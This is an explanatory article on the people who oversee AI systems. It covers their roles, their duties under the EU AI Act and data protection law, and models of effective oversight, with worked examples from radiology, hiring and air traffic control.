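# Human Oversight Personnel for AI Systems: Their Role, Duties and Independence

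## Who are the overseers of an AI system, and how do they differ from its operators?

Human overseers of an AI system are people whom an organisation assigns to watch the system, judge whether it is going wrong, and step in when it is. Examples include a radiologist who rejects a computer's reading of a scan and a control-room technician who orders a driverless car to stop somewhere safe when it cannot handle a situation. The practice is older than modern AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have studied how people supervise automation in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production for decades. Much of the current interest comes from law, above all the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which makes human oversight compulsory for high-risk AI systems, including systems for hiring, credit scoring and medicine.

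AI systems have human overseers because some risk remains even after a developer has tested a system, checked its training data and secured it against attack. Designers build for the conditions they expect. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the EU's data protection supervisor, gives the example of a self-driving car that depends on road markings, which may be missing, damaged or deliberately altered. A model can also lose accuracy over time as the cases it handles change, a problem known as drift. Even a system that runs exactly as designed can treat one group of people unfairly, and somebody has to recognise the unfairness.

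Human oversight under *Article 14* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that "persist despite the application of other requirements". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) locates those other requirements in Articles 9 to 13 and Article 15, which cover such things as risk management, training data, technical documentation and cybersecurity. One working group at a 2025 research seminar in Germany accordingly described oversight as the last layer of risk mitigation, and added that it depends heavily on the other layers (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, *Challenges of Human Oversight*). That seems right, since an overseer whose system keeps no usable records has very little information to work with.

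### Overseers, operators, providers and deployers

An overseer is a person whom an organisation has deliberately assigned to monitor an AI system and to intervene to reduce its risks. Someone has to give the overseer the role, the training and a place in the organisation, so a clerk who happens to notice a strange result is not an overseer, though noticing it is useful. An operator is a person who uses or runs the system to get its task done.

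Overseers and operators are easiest to tell apart when they are different people with different aims. *Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who talks to a mental-health chatbot while an overseer follows the exchange, watching for danger signs such as talk of suicide. The patient wants help, while the overseer wants to know whether that help is safe. Driverless taxis divide the roles in a similar way. In a scenario from the seminar report, one person oversees a whole fleet remotely and does not watch any vehicle continuously. The vehicles alert this person in critical situations but make split-second decisions automatically, and the only thing passengers can do is contact the overseer.

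Overseers need not be experts in the task. A doctor or judge can assess a single output on its merits, but Ditz and colleagues note that other overseers learn to recognise the failures of AI systems without being able to do the system's job. Under the AI Act, overseers can be third parties or employees who use the system for their own work, as the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explained in a talk summarised by Langer and colleagues. People who use an AI system privately have no duty to oversee it.

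Providers and deployers are usually organisations but occasionally individuals. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A software company that sells a tool for screening job applicants is a provider, the employer that buys the tool is a deployer, and the hiring manager who uses it is an operator. A bank that builds a credit model for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

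In the everyday sense, an operator is the person at the controls, and this is the useful sense for working out who checks whom. The word has at least two other meanings in this field. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, which holds the AI Act's definitions, "operator" is an umbrella term for providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. The EDPS uses "human operator" for the overseer, the person who monitors a system and can intervene. The same word can therefore refer to a company that imports software, the manager who uses it, or the person who checks on it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left the definitions of provider, deployer and operator unchanged.

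### The task layer and the oversight layer

The most developed account of these roles comes from Gaube and colleagues, a group of twenty researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, most of whom had attended the German seminar. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity aimed at "sufficiently mitigating risks" that arise when someone uses an AI system for a particular job. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. By saying "sufficiently", the researchers acknowledge that no oversight removes every risk. Under their definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person sit at a screen is not enough on its own.

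The framework has two main parts, a task layer and an oversight layer. The task layer contains the task, the AI system, the people who use the system, and the rules and routines of the organisation around them. The oversight layer above it has its own task (reducing risk), personnel and organisation, and often its own technology, such as dashboards and alarms. Overseers monitor the task layer and intervene to correct it. The AI system is essential to the task layer, but humans are optional there because some systems run without a user. The oversight layer requires humans, while its technology is optional.

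Overseers watch the software together with its operators and their working conditions, so the remedy for a problem may be to retrain the staff or revise a procedure without changing the model.

Gaube and colleagues argue that the oversight layer usually has to split into at least three:

- **Real-time oversight** means checking outputs as they occur, with the power to halt, change or override a single output before it does harm.
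- **Systemic oversight** means looking at performance across many cases and over longer periods, then recalibrating, retraining or redesigning the system, or changing the way people work with it.
- **Compliance oversight** means enforcing the duties that come from regulation and contracts.

Oversight is split into layers because some failures cannot be seen in individual decisions. If a hiring tool scores one group of applicants lower than another, the pattern shows only across many applications, and the person who handles them one at a time never sees it. Overseers at different layers therefore have to communicate, and one who meets a problem too large to fix on the spot passes it upwards.

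Under the scheme's general definition, compliance overseers monitor the task "in real-time", but in its medical example they conduct periodic audits and respond to serious incidents. The example is the more plausible guide to how they would work.

### A head scan, layer by layer

In that example, the task is to detect an acute haemorrhage (fresh bleeding inside the skull) on CT scans of the head. An AI tool analyses each scan, highlights suspect regions and gives the probability of a bleed. A radiologist or an emergency clinician reviews the marked regions, interprets the images and decides on treatment, often under time pressure. A missed bleed can be fatal, and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary intervention. All of this belongs to the task layer, along with the hospital's clinical protocols and its image archive.

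In the simplest version of the oversight layer there are two people. A senior radiologist audits decisions and looks for problems in the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift in the tool. Software supports them by recording diagnoses for later audit and flagging possible mistakes. The hospital has to contribute as well, by setting aside time for review and giving front-line radiologists a channel to their senior colleague. A longer version of the example in Gaube and colleagues fills in all three kinds of oversight:

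| Layer | Who | What they look at | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reporting the scan | The tool's output for one patient | Continuously, during clinical work | Ignore or override the output; escalate an urgent case |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety and quality teams, system designers | Error patterns, clusters of overrides, effects of software updates | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents | Restrict or suspend the tool; have it retrained or redesigned |
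| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, reports of harm, use outside the approved purpose | At periodic audits, and after serious incidents | Order retraining; restrict use; withdraw certification |

Suppose the tool mistakes a harmless calcification for a bleed, one of its documented weaknesses. The radiologist compares the highlighted region with the rest of the image and the patient's history, decides that the tool is wrong, and corrects the report. This protects the current patient, but the tool has not changed and could make the same mistake with the next patient who has a similar calcification, so the radiologist also files a discrepancy report.

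The report means little by itself, since every tool makes mistakes. But a few weeks later the safety officer may find twenty such reports, most of them involving one newly installed scanner whose images differ from those in the training data. The hospital can then restrict the tool to certain groups of patients, or suspend it and notify the vendor. If the tool no longer meets the standard it was certified to, the case goes to the compliance layer, where officials can order retraining or withdraw the certificate. Each of these people has found a problem that the others would have had difficulty seeing.

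### One person, two roles

The radiologist appears twice in this example, first as a user of the tool in the task layer and then as its real-time overseer. The human figures in the framework "represent roles not individuals", so the same person can fill more than one role.

The framework's other cases show that the same person often both uses an AI system and oversees it. In the hiring example, an AI system scores recorded job interviews. The hiring manager uses the scores to choose whom to invite, and must also notice when poor audio or an unfamiliar accent has spoiled a transcript and therefore the score. The overlap is even greater with automated insulin pumps, where the person with diabetes is both the end-user and the main real-time overseer, comparing the device's advice with symptoms such as shakiness or sweating. This is consistent with the Act, under which private users have no duty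 to oversee, because the framework describes who is actually in a position to oversee a system rather than who is legally required to.

The arrangement makes practical sense because the radiologist already has the scan open and knows how to read it, and bringing in a second specialist for every case would take time that an emergency patient may not have. But an operator who is also the overseer has to monitor her own reliance on the tool, and people are not very good at this. They tend to rely too much on a machine's output and to miss or excuse its errors, which is known as automation bias. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong.

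Incentives can have the same effect. The hiring manager answers to a group leader for filling posts quickly, but the remedy for a doubtful score is to ignore it and assess the applicant from scratch, which is slow. Adding a second overseer does not necessarily solve the problem. When Gaube and colleagues wrote out the roles in the hiring case, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two formally designated overseers. Their air traffic control example combines the two approaches, with controllers overseeing the AI tools as part of their ordinary work and compliance staff kept separate from operations. The framework can describe either arrangement, but it does not settle how much distance overseers ought to have from the people who run and build a system.

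### Other people who check AI systems

Several other roles resemble the overseer's and are easy to confuse with it.

An **internal validator** works for the organisation that uses a model and examines whether it performs as expected and where its limits lie, generally before anyone relies on it. The role is most settled in banking. The key idea in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US banking regulators issued in April 2026, is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts with enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the bank to get things changed. Validation includes monitoring a model once it is in use, so the role overlaps with systemic oversight, but a validator also examines the model's design and assumptions. The guidance is not binding. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it can serve only as an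 example for validating chatbots and AI agents.

A **test witness** attends a test that someone else runs, or follows it live, to confirm how it was done and what it showed. The witness checks the evidence about a system and is not responsible for protecting a patient or passenger. The AI Act's conformity assessment bodies are third parties with a wider job, which includes testing, certification and inspection.

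A **safety operator** sits in a self-driving vehicle during a trial on public roads, ready to take over. Despite the name, this person is an overseer for most of the journey, because the vehicle drives itself. They become an operator in the ordinary sense when they grab the wheel, perhaps with a second's notice. Such trials can fall under what the Act calls testing in real-world conditions, which means temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data and check that a system conforms to the rules.

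An **outside evaluator** assesses an AI system without being employed by the company that built it. Some evaluators have little more access than a customer would. Others, known as embedded evaluators, work inside the company and can see its internal systems. Evaluators may know a system better than any of its overseers do, but they usually produce a report, and someone else decides whether to act on it. Gaube and colleagues define overseers as having the power to intervene as well as to monitor, so an evaluator who can only report informs overseers but does not count as one.

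## What does the law require of overseers?

The EU AI Act also treats the power to intervene as central to oversight, but it gives overseers hardly any instructions. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 requires deployers to choose suitable overseers and support them. Neither article puts a duty on the employee overseeing the system, and neither applies before 2 December 2027.

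### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14, in the European Commission's text, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively for as long as it is in use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a provider can build in a button that halts the system. It can also specify that a second clinician reread some of the scans a tool has marked as clear, though only the hospital can carry that out.

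Paragraph 4 lists five things that overseers must be in a position to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The tool that scores recorded job interviews, from the hiring example above, shows what each might involve:

- (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions. The overseer of the interview tool would need to know that bad audio can spoil a transcript, and have some way of noticing when it has.
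- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. A score of 62 might be a percentile, a probability or a sum of points, and the overseer has to know which.
- (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The hiring manager can ignore a score, or invite someone the tool ranked low.
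- (e) Intervene in the system's operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Point (b) requires only awareness of automation bias. An overseer can be aware of the bias and still defer to the system, so a provider that puts a warning on the screen may satisfy the wording of the law without changing anyone's behaviour. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), suggests a more demanding measure in its guide to human oversight. The provider adds a "forced error" mode that makes the system produce some wrong outputs on purpose, and the deployer records whether staff notice. In AESIA's example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to reject it and enter the right one. The mode works only in test environments, because in live use someone could act on a deliberate error.

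According to AESIA, points (d) and (e) determine how much control people really have. It distinguishes a human in the loop, who intervenes in every action before it takes effect, from a human on the loop, who checks afterwards and can reverse what the system did. For high-risk systems it usually recommends a human in the loop, because some harm to people's rights is hard to undo, though it concedes that the volume of actions often makes this impossible. In its insulin pump example, the pump therefore waits for a doctor to approve each dose. Many patients would find that unworkable, and in the pump example from Gaube and colleagues, the patient is the main real-time overseer. AESIA's guide is not binding, and Article 14 does not specify which arrangement to use.

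### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes systems that identify faces in a crowd by comparing them with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. An officer who countersigns a colleague's conclusion without looking at the images would not meet that standard.

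The two-person check can be waived for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where another EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. Article 26 still prohibits police who search recorded footage after the event from making a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the system's output.

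### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the text reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide, *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. The Act does not set a qualification, a number of training hours or a maximum caseload.

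Authority and support are probably the hardest of these to verify. A hiring manager may have an override button but not feel free to use it if they must justify every override in writing to a superior who wants the post filled quickly. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, is more specific than the Act. It recommends that the job description expressly mention the power to override, and that operators be able to halt an entire system without risk of reprisal. The checklist is a reasonable guide to what authority might mean in practice, though the EDPS does not present it as a test of legal compliance.

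The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow those instructions, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the public body that enforces the Act). After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

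Overseers are most likely to notice a problem, but the deployer has the legal duty to suspend use of the system and report the problem. Without a channel for overseers to raise problems, like the radiologist's discrepancy reports, the deployer may never learn that it has to act.

### Who answers to the regulator

Article 99 of the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for providers and deployers that breach these duties, with lower caps for small companies. An employee assigned to oversight faces no fine under Article 99 for missing an error, but whether they are personally liable depends on other laws.

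People who work for themselves are a partial exception. A self-employed recruiter who uses a high-risk tool has the deployer's duties, including the duty to assign oversight to someone competent, usually herself.

A deployer can also become a provider without meaning to. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) warns that this can happen when an organisation uses a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose, or builds an agent to sift CVs. The organisation would then have to meet Article 14's design requirements as well as assign people to oversee the system.

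### No required separation from operators

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires the overseer to be a different person from the operator. Article 14 refers only to people "to whom human oversight is assigned". Article 26 expressly leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities when it carries out the oversight measures the provider has specified. Recital 91, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, refers in a single phrase to the persons assigned to implement the instructions for use and human oversight, and calls for the same competence, training and authority in both tasks.

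Even the rule that two people must separately check a biometric system's results does not require them to be independent of the work they check. Under recital 73, both can come from the same organisation, and one can be the person operating the system. The Act does require independence where its drafters wanted it, as with notified bodies, the outside organisations that certify some systems.

A deployer could still combine the roles so badly that it breaks the law. A manager who has two minutes per candidate and loses a bonus for every delay arguably lacks "the necessary support" to oversee the tool she depends on. But this argument relies on general wording, and a court or regulator would have to accept it. The EDPS goes further in its checklist, recommending that operators do no other tasks while overseeing and that more than one person independently review decisions with legal effects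 or a high impact on individuals.

### Dates, standards and guidance

The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason was that the technical standards were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as hiring, credit and education. For AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

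According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), Annex III systems placed on the market before the December 2027 date come under the requirements only if they are substantially modified afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified. An employer that buys an interview tool in 2027 and does not substantially modify it could use it for years without these oversight duties.

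The amendment also softened the Act's general duty of AI literacy, which had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. According to Cooley, under the new wording the Commission and member states "support and facilitate" that learning. Article 26's requirement to train overseers is separate, so once it applies, an employer cannot rely on the softer wording to avoid that training.

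The planned standard for human oversight has also changed. AESIA's December 2025 guide refers to prEN 18229-1, a planned standard that was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. By May 2026 that draft covered only logging, according to the title page of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, which the German standards institute DIN published in August 2026 for comments until 7 October. CEN and CENELEC had planned to have the AI Act standards available by the end of 2026. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

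Judging by its table of contents, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) seems more practical than Article 14. It has clauses on how quickly an overseer must react, overload, testing for automation bias, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. It sorts oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review, so it appears to allow more checking afterwards than AESIA would. The only clause with reviewer independence in its heading concerns remote biometric identification.

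Official guidance on these duties is more limited. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, deal only with whether a system is high-risk. They are not binding, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on what providers and deployers must do.

Under the draft, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category simply by adding a human reviewer, because the category depends on what the system is for. A system that scores and ranks job candidates is high-risk regardless of who reviews the scores. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system performs a minor task, such as extracting information from CVs or scheduling interviews.

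*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), an economic model of liability for failed oversight, attributes to the draft the rule that a human reviewer does not change a system's classification if that person cannot in fact overturn its output. The Commission's section on human involvement is stricter, because even a reviewer with full power to overturn the output does not change the category. But the idea that a powerless reviewer does not count has good support elsewhere. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override an output. The draft also says that a tool that looks for inconsistencies in past human decisions can escape the high-risk category only if it is not meant to change the earlier assessment without "proper" human review, which the Commission takes to mean a meaningful and comprehensive look at the original evidence together with the tool's result.

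All of this is hard to check from outside. Bauer points out that a regulator can see that a company assigned and trained someone, but this doesn't prove the person could catch and correct a mistake. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* similarly concludes that checklists drawn from Article 14 are easy to apply but may not achieve the Act's aim of reducing risk. Forced-error tests are more convincing because they measure what overseers do, although people may be more alert when they know they are being tested.

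### Other legal tests of human involvement

Under data protection law, the rights of a person affected by a decision depend on whether a human was involved enough for the decision to count as a human one.

**The GDPR**, the EU's general data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them (Article 22). Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

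Article 22 does not define how much human involvement is enough. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, the involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. An employer that relies heavily on a vendor's interview scores could face the same argument.

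**The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025** replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The government can add detail by regulation. The Act is more permissive than the GDPR about solely automated decisions. Organisations can generally make significant decisions this way, provided they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

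**California's rules on automated decisions**, issued by the state's privacy agency, apply from 1 January 2027 to covered businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions. They contain the most exact definition of human involvement. A human is involved only if that person knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If a person meets all three conditions, the technology falls outside the rules. Otherwise, the business generally has to give notice before using it, explain its use on request, and offer an opt-out unless an exception applies. One exception covers hiring tools used solely to assess ability to do the job, if they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate.

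### One hiring system under four laws

Suppose 300 people apply for a job and each records a 15-minute interview. An AI tool scores and ranks the recordings. The hiring manager watches the top 20 and invites eight of those candidates to meet her. She rejects the 280 applicants ranked lower without opening their files. She has had training, and the software lets her change any score.

| Law | What the reviewer needs | The 280 unread applications |
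|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Competence, training, authority and support; the five abilities in Article 14 | No express duty to review each one, but the employer must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the tool |
| GDPR | Authority and competence to change the decision; consideration of all relevant data | Probably solely automated rejections, so the employer needs an exception |
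| UK Act of 2025 | Meaningful involvement in the decision | Probably solely automated, but generally lawful with safeguards |
| California's rules | Ability to interpret the output, actual analysis of it and other relevant information, authority to change the result | No human involvement as defined, so the automated-decision rules apply |

The AI Act sets the strictest requirements for the manager's abilities, but it is the least explicit about what she does with a particular file. She could have every ability listed in Article 14 and use none of them on the 280. The other three laws depend on her involvement in each decision, and her power to change a score does little for an applicant whose file she never opened.

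To bring those rejections outside the automated-decision rules, she would have to examine each case before deciding. Watching all 280 recordings would take 70 hours, and the employer bought the tool to avoid that work. Reading transcripts and application forms and looking more closely at doubtful scores might be enough, but none of the laws sets a minimum time per candidate. California's wording at least makes clear that she must analyse something besides the score.

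The AI Act would still apply to the tool even with a full review, because the tool would still be scoring job candidates. But a full review could take the hiring decision outside GDPR Article 22, the UK's safeguards for automated decisions and California's rules on them. This gives employers a reason to claim meaningful review under data protection law, and regulators a reason to ask for evidence, such as how often the manager opened a low-ranked file and how often she changed the result.

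Individual review also has limits as a safeguard. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention (2025)*, a document on how to judge human involvement in algorithmic decisions, warns that attention to the review process can hide the larger problem that the decision itself, or the use of an algorithm to make it, is wrong. If facial expressions in a recording do not indicate how well someone would do the job, a manager does not make the selection fair by carefully checking every expression score. She would need the standing to tell her employer to stop using those scores.

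## What does an overseer's work consist of?

Overseers work in a repeating cycle, using the abilities that Article 14 lists. They monitor, assess the risk in what they see, decide whether to act, and intervene if they need to. Gaube and colleagues model this as a control loop, like the one in a thermostat, because every intervention changes the situation that the overseer monitors next. Overseers also record what they did and escalate problems they cannot fix themselves. These two tasks are easy to neglect because they mostly help with future cases.

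### The oversight cycle

To monitor a system, an overseer needs signs that an output may be wrong, and the output alone rarely provides them. In the hiring example, the manager who reviews interview scores has a warning tool that tracks audio quality and transcription errors. Her duty is to check whether each applicant's score is fit to use. She needs training to recognise a garbled transcript and permission to open the recording. Gaube and colleagues add that information must be available in time, and that the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. A warning is useless if it arrives after the rejection letters have gone out, and she may never notice one among forty others.

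Assessing risk means judging how likely it is that something is wrong and how much harm would follow. An automated insulin pump, for example, adjusts its doses based on readings from a glucose sensor. If the sensor reports a dangerous low at three in the morning, the wearer may be in danger or may be lying on the sensor, which can cause a false reading. The wearer's duty is to compare the reading with any symptoms, recent meals and exercise, while allowing for being half asleep. This takes practice in reading glucose trends and a second source of evidence, such as a fingerstick blood test. The wearer also needs, and has, the authority to overrule the device.

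Deciding is hardest when there is little time. Suppose a tool predicts that two aircraft will come too close and recommends a new path for one of them. The air traffic controller has to settle on a safe path before that happens. She can accept, adjust or override the recommendation, or check with the pilot or a supervisor. In her own sector, she can override it without first asking anyone. If the tool seems unreliable, she can switch off the function that recommends paths and return to manual procedures. She needs expertise in traffic patterns and aircraft performance, and she needs to know where other aircraft are heading, because a new path that resolves one conflict can create another.

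An intervention has to be workable when it is needed, and it can carry its own risks. Air traffic controllers cannot halt everything, because aircraft cannot stop in the air. Many air traffic organisations therefore keep a basic backup system with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely. Staff have to know when to switch to it, how to use it and who may order the switch. Supervisors can also adjust controllers' workload instead of changing the software. If a controller has too much traffic to check the tool's advice properly, the supervisor has a duty to spread the load, for example by splitting the sector.

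Overseers keep records so that other people can find out later what happened and why. Air traffic control systems log every action controllers take, including their conversations with pilots, so investigators can replay an incident. An insulin pump also keeps a log, but it may not show that the wearer was ill or had been running, which could explain an unusual dose. A useful record therefore includes the overseer's reasons. Reporting errors also requires access and skill. To file a discrepancy report, a radiologist needs access to the reporting system and must be able to describe the error well enough for a colleague to recognise it elsewhere.

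Escalation means reporting a problem to someone with the authority to fix it. The hiring manager can disregard a single score, but only a technician or compliance officer can stop the scoring tool. If she sees several bad transcripts from applicants with the same accent, she has a duty to report the pattern to one of them. She needs to know whom to contact and how much evidence they expect. In air traffic control, supervisors report incidents to design, safety and legal teams, which in turn tell controllers when a procedure changes.

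### Four conditions for effective oversight

An overseer can complete every step of this cycle without protecting anyone. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs power to change the outcome, knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions to be effective.

Overseers lack power when a stop button does not work, or when their organisation ignores their actions by default. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the British exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

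People can have controls but know too little to use them, as happened with Boeing's 737 MAX. The aircraft's automated flight-control software, MCAS, sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. According to the EDPS, pilots hesitated or struggled to override it in emergencies because Boeing had told them too little about it and their training was inadequate. This contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. MCAS was conventional automation, not machine learning, but an overseer who does not understand an AI system could face the same difficulty.

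Self-control means being able to choose a course of action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles in a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander, even with a working stop button, good training and every intention of using both. Severe lack of sleep can have the same effect. Telling the overseer to pay attention probably won't help much, so the employer has to change the job, for instance by adding variety and feedback. Someone who hits a stop button by reflex when a factory robot is about to injure a colleague still counts as self-controlled, because self-control doesn't require slow deliberation.

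An overseer lacks fitting intentions when they do not want to reduce the risk, or want something else more. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could deliberately downgrade applicants of colour whom the system had ranked highly. A hiring manager may want to invite only the candidates who look strongest on paper, even when treating applicants fairly would mean inviting others. Bored overseers may override good outputs to feel needed.

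Sterz and colleagues consider a person morally responsible for reducing a risk if that person has the power, knowledge and self-control to do so. They therefore summarise an overseer's effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this view, an overseer whose stop button doesn't work is not morally responsible for failing to stop the machine, even if her job description includes stopping it. They note that legal responsibility can differ.

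The conditions are useful for finding out why oversight failed, but they are harder to apply beforehand. An overseer needs "sufficient" knowledge, a term Sterz and colleagues leave vague on purpose because overseeing a factory robot requires different knowledge from overseeing an admissions tool. An employer still has to find out whether a particular overseer knows enough, and one way is to measure how well she tells wrong outputs from right ones.

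### Monitoring as signal detection

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to the overseer's work. The theory describes how people pick out a signal from background noise. Here the signal is a wrong or unfair output. Flagging one is a hit, and overlooking one is a miss. Flagging a correct output is a false alarm, and leaving it alone is a correct rejection.

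Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs a day, of which 2% are wrong. If the overseer flags 70% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones, she catches 14 of the 20 errors, misses 6, and flags 49 of the 980 correct outputs. Only 14 of her 63 flags, or 22%, are for actual errors.

A careful overseer can have a figure this low. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a low rate of false alarms produces more false alarms than caught errors. The share of her alarms that are real errors falls as the system improves. If only 0.2% of outputs were wrong, the same overseer would catch one or two errors a day among about 50 false alarms. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system is highly reliable, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. After a long period without bad consequences, they can develop what psychologists call learned carelessness.

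Two things determine the overseer's results. Her sensitivity is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Her threshold is how much evidence of an error she wants before she flags an output. Psychologists usually measure sensitivity with a number called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For this overseer, d′ is 0.524 − (−1.645), or about 2.17. Someone who flags right and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of zero, because the flags don't help tell the two apart.

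The overseer can change her threshold without becoming any better at recognising errors. With d′ fixed at 2.17, the standard model, which assumes two bell curves of equal width, gives these results:

| Evidence she requires | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Flags justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More | 10 | 10 | about 15 | 40% |
| As in the example | 14 | 6 | 49 | 22% |
| Less | 18 | 2 | about 184 | 9% |

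The threshold for flagging an output depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. If p is the probability that the output is wrong, the overseer should flag it when p times the harm of a miss exceeds (1 − p) times the harm of a false alarm. If missing a bleed on a head scan is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary second look, she should flag any output with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. If a miss is only four times as bad, she should flag only those with more than a 20% chance. In the table, requiring less evidence than in the example catches four more errors but adds about 135 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 34 times as bad as a false alarm.

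*The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* applies similar reasoning to software that checks pills. The software should flag pills readily, because a missed error could lead to a patient getting the wrong medicine, while a false alarm may briefly disrupt a pharmacist's work.

Overseers may not choose the best threshold for questioning an AI system's output if their misses harm someone else. For example, a false alarm gives a hiring manager extra work, but if she misses a bad score, the applicant loses the interview and the manager may never find out. She will therefore probably require too much evidence before she questions a score. Her employer should set the threshold explicitly and give her time to apply it.

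Telling overseers to flag more outputs changes only their threshold. To raise their sensitivity, an employer has to give them better information, better training or more time. If the overseer's sensitivity (d′) rose from 2.17 to 3, she could catch 18 errors instead of 14, with about 42 false alarms instead of 49.

Unfair outputs are harder to count because someone first has to choose a standard of fairness. Two overseers may see the same gap between two groups' scores and disagree about whether it is an error. Their hit rates mean little until the organisation has chosen a standard.

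### How many people the work takes

Reading 1,000 outputs a day at two minutes each takes more than 33 hours, over an hour more than four people can work in eight-hour shifts without breaks. The 63 flagged outputs need a closer look, which adds another 10.5 hours at ten minutes each. The lowest threshold in the table would produce about 202 flags, which would take nearly 34 hours to review. A single overseer working eight hours would have 29 seconds for each of the 1,000 outputs and no time to follow up on any of them.

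Two minutes may also be too short for independent judgment. Seeing the system's answer first can bias a person's judgment towards it, so Sterz and colleagues suggest letting overseers reach a view before they see the output. The overseer then has to do a good part of the original task, so the organisation loses much of the time it wanted the system to save.

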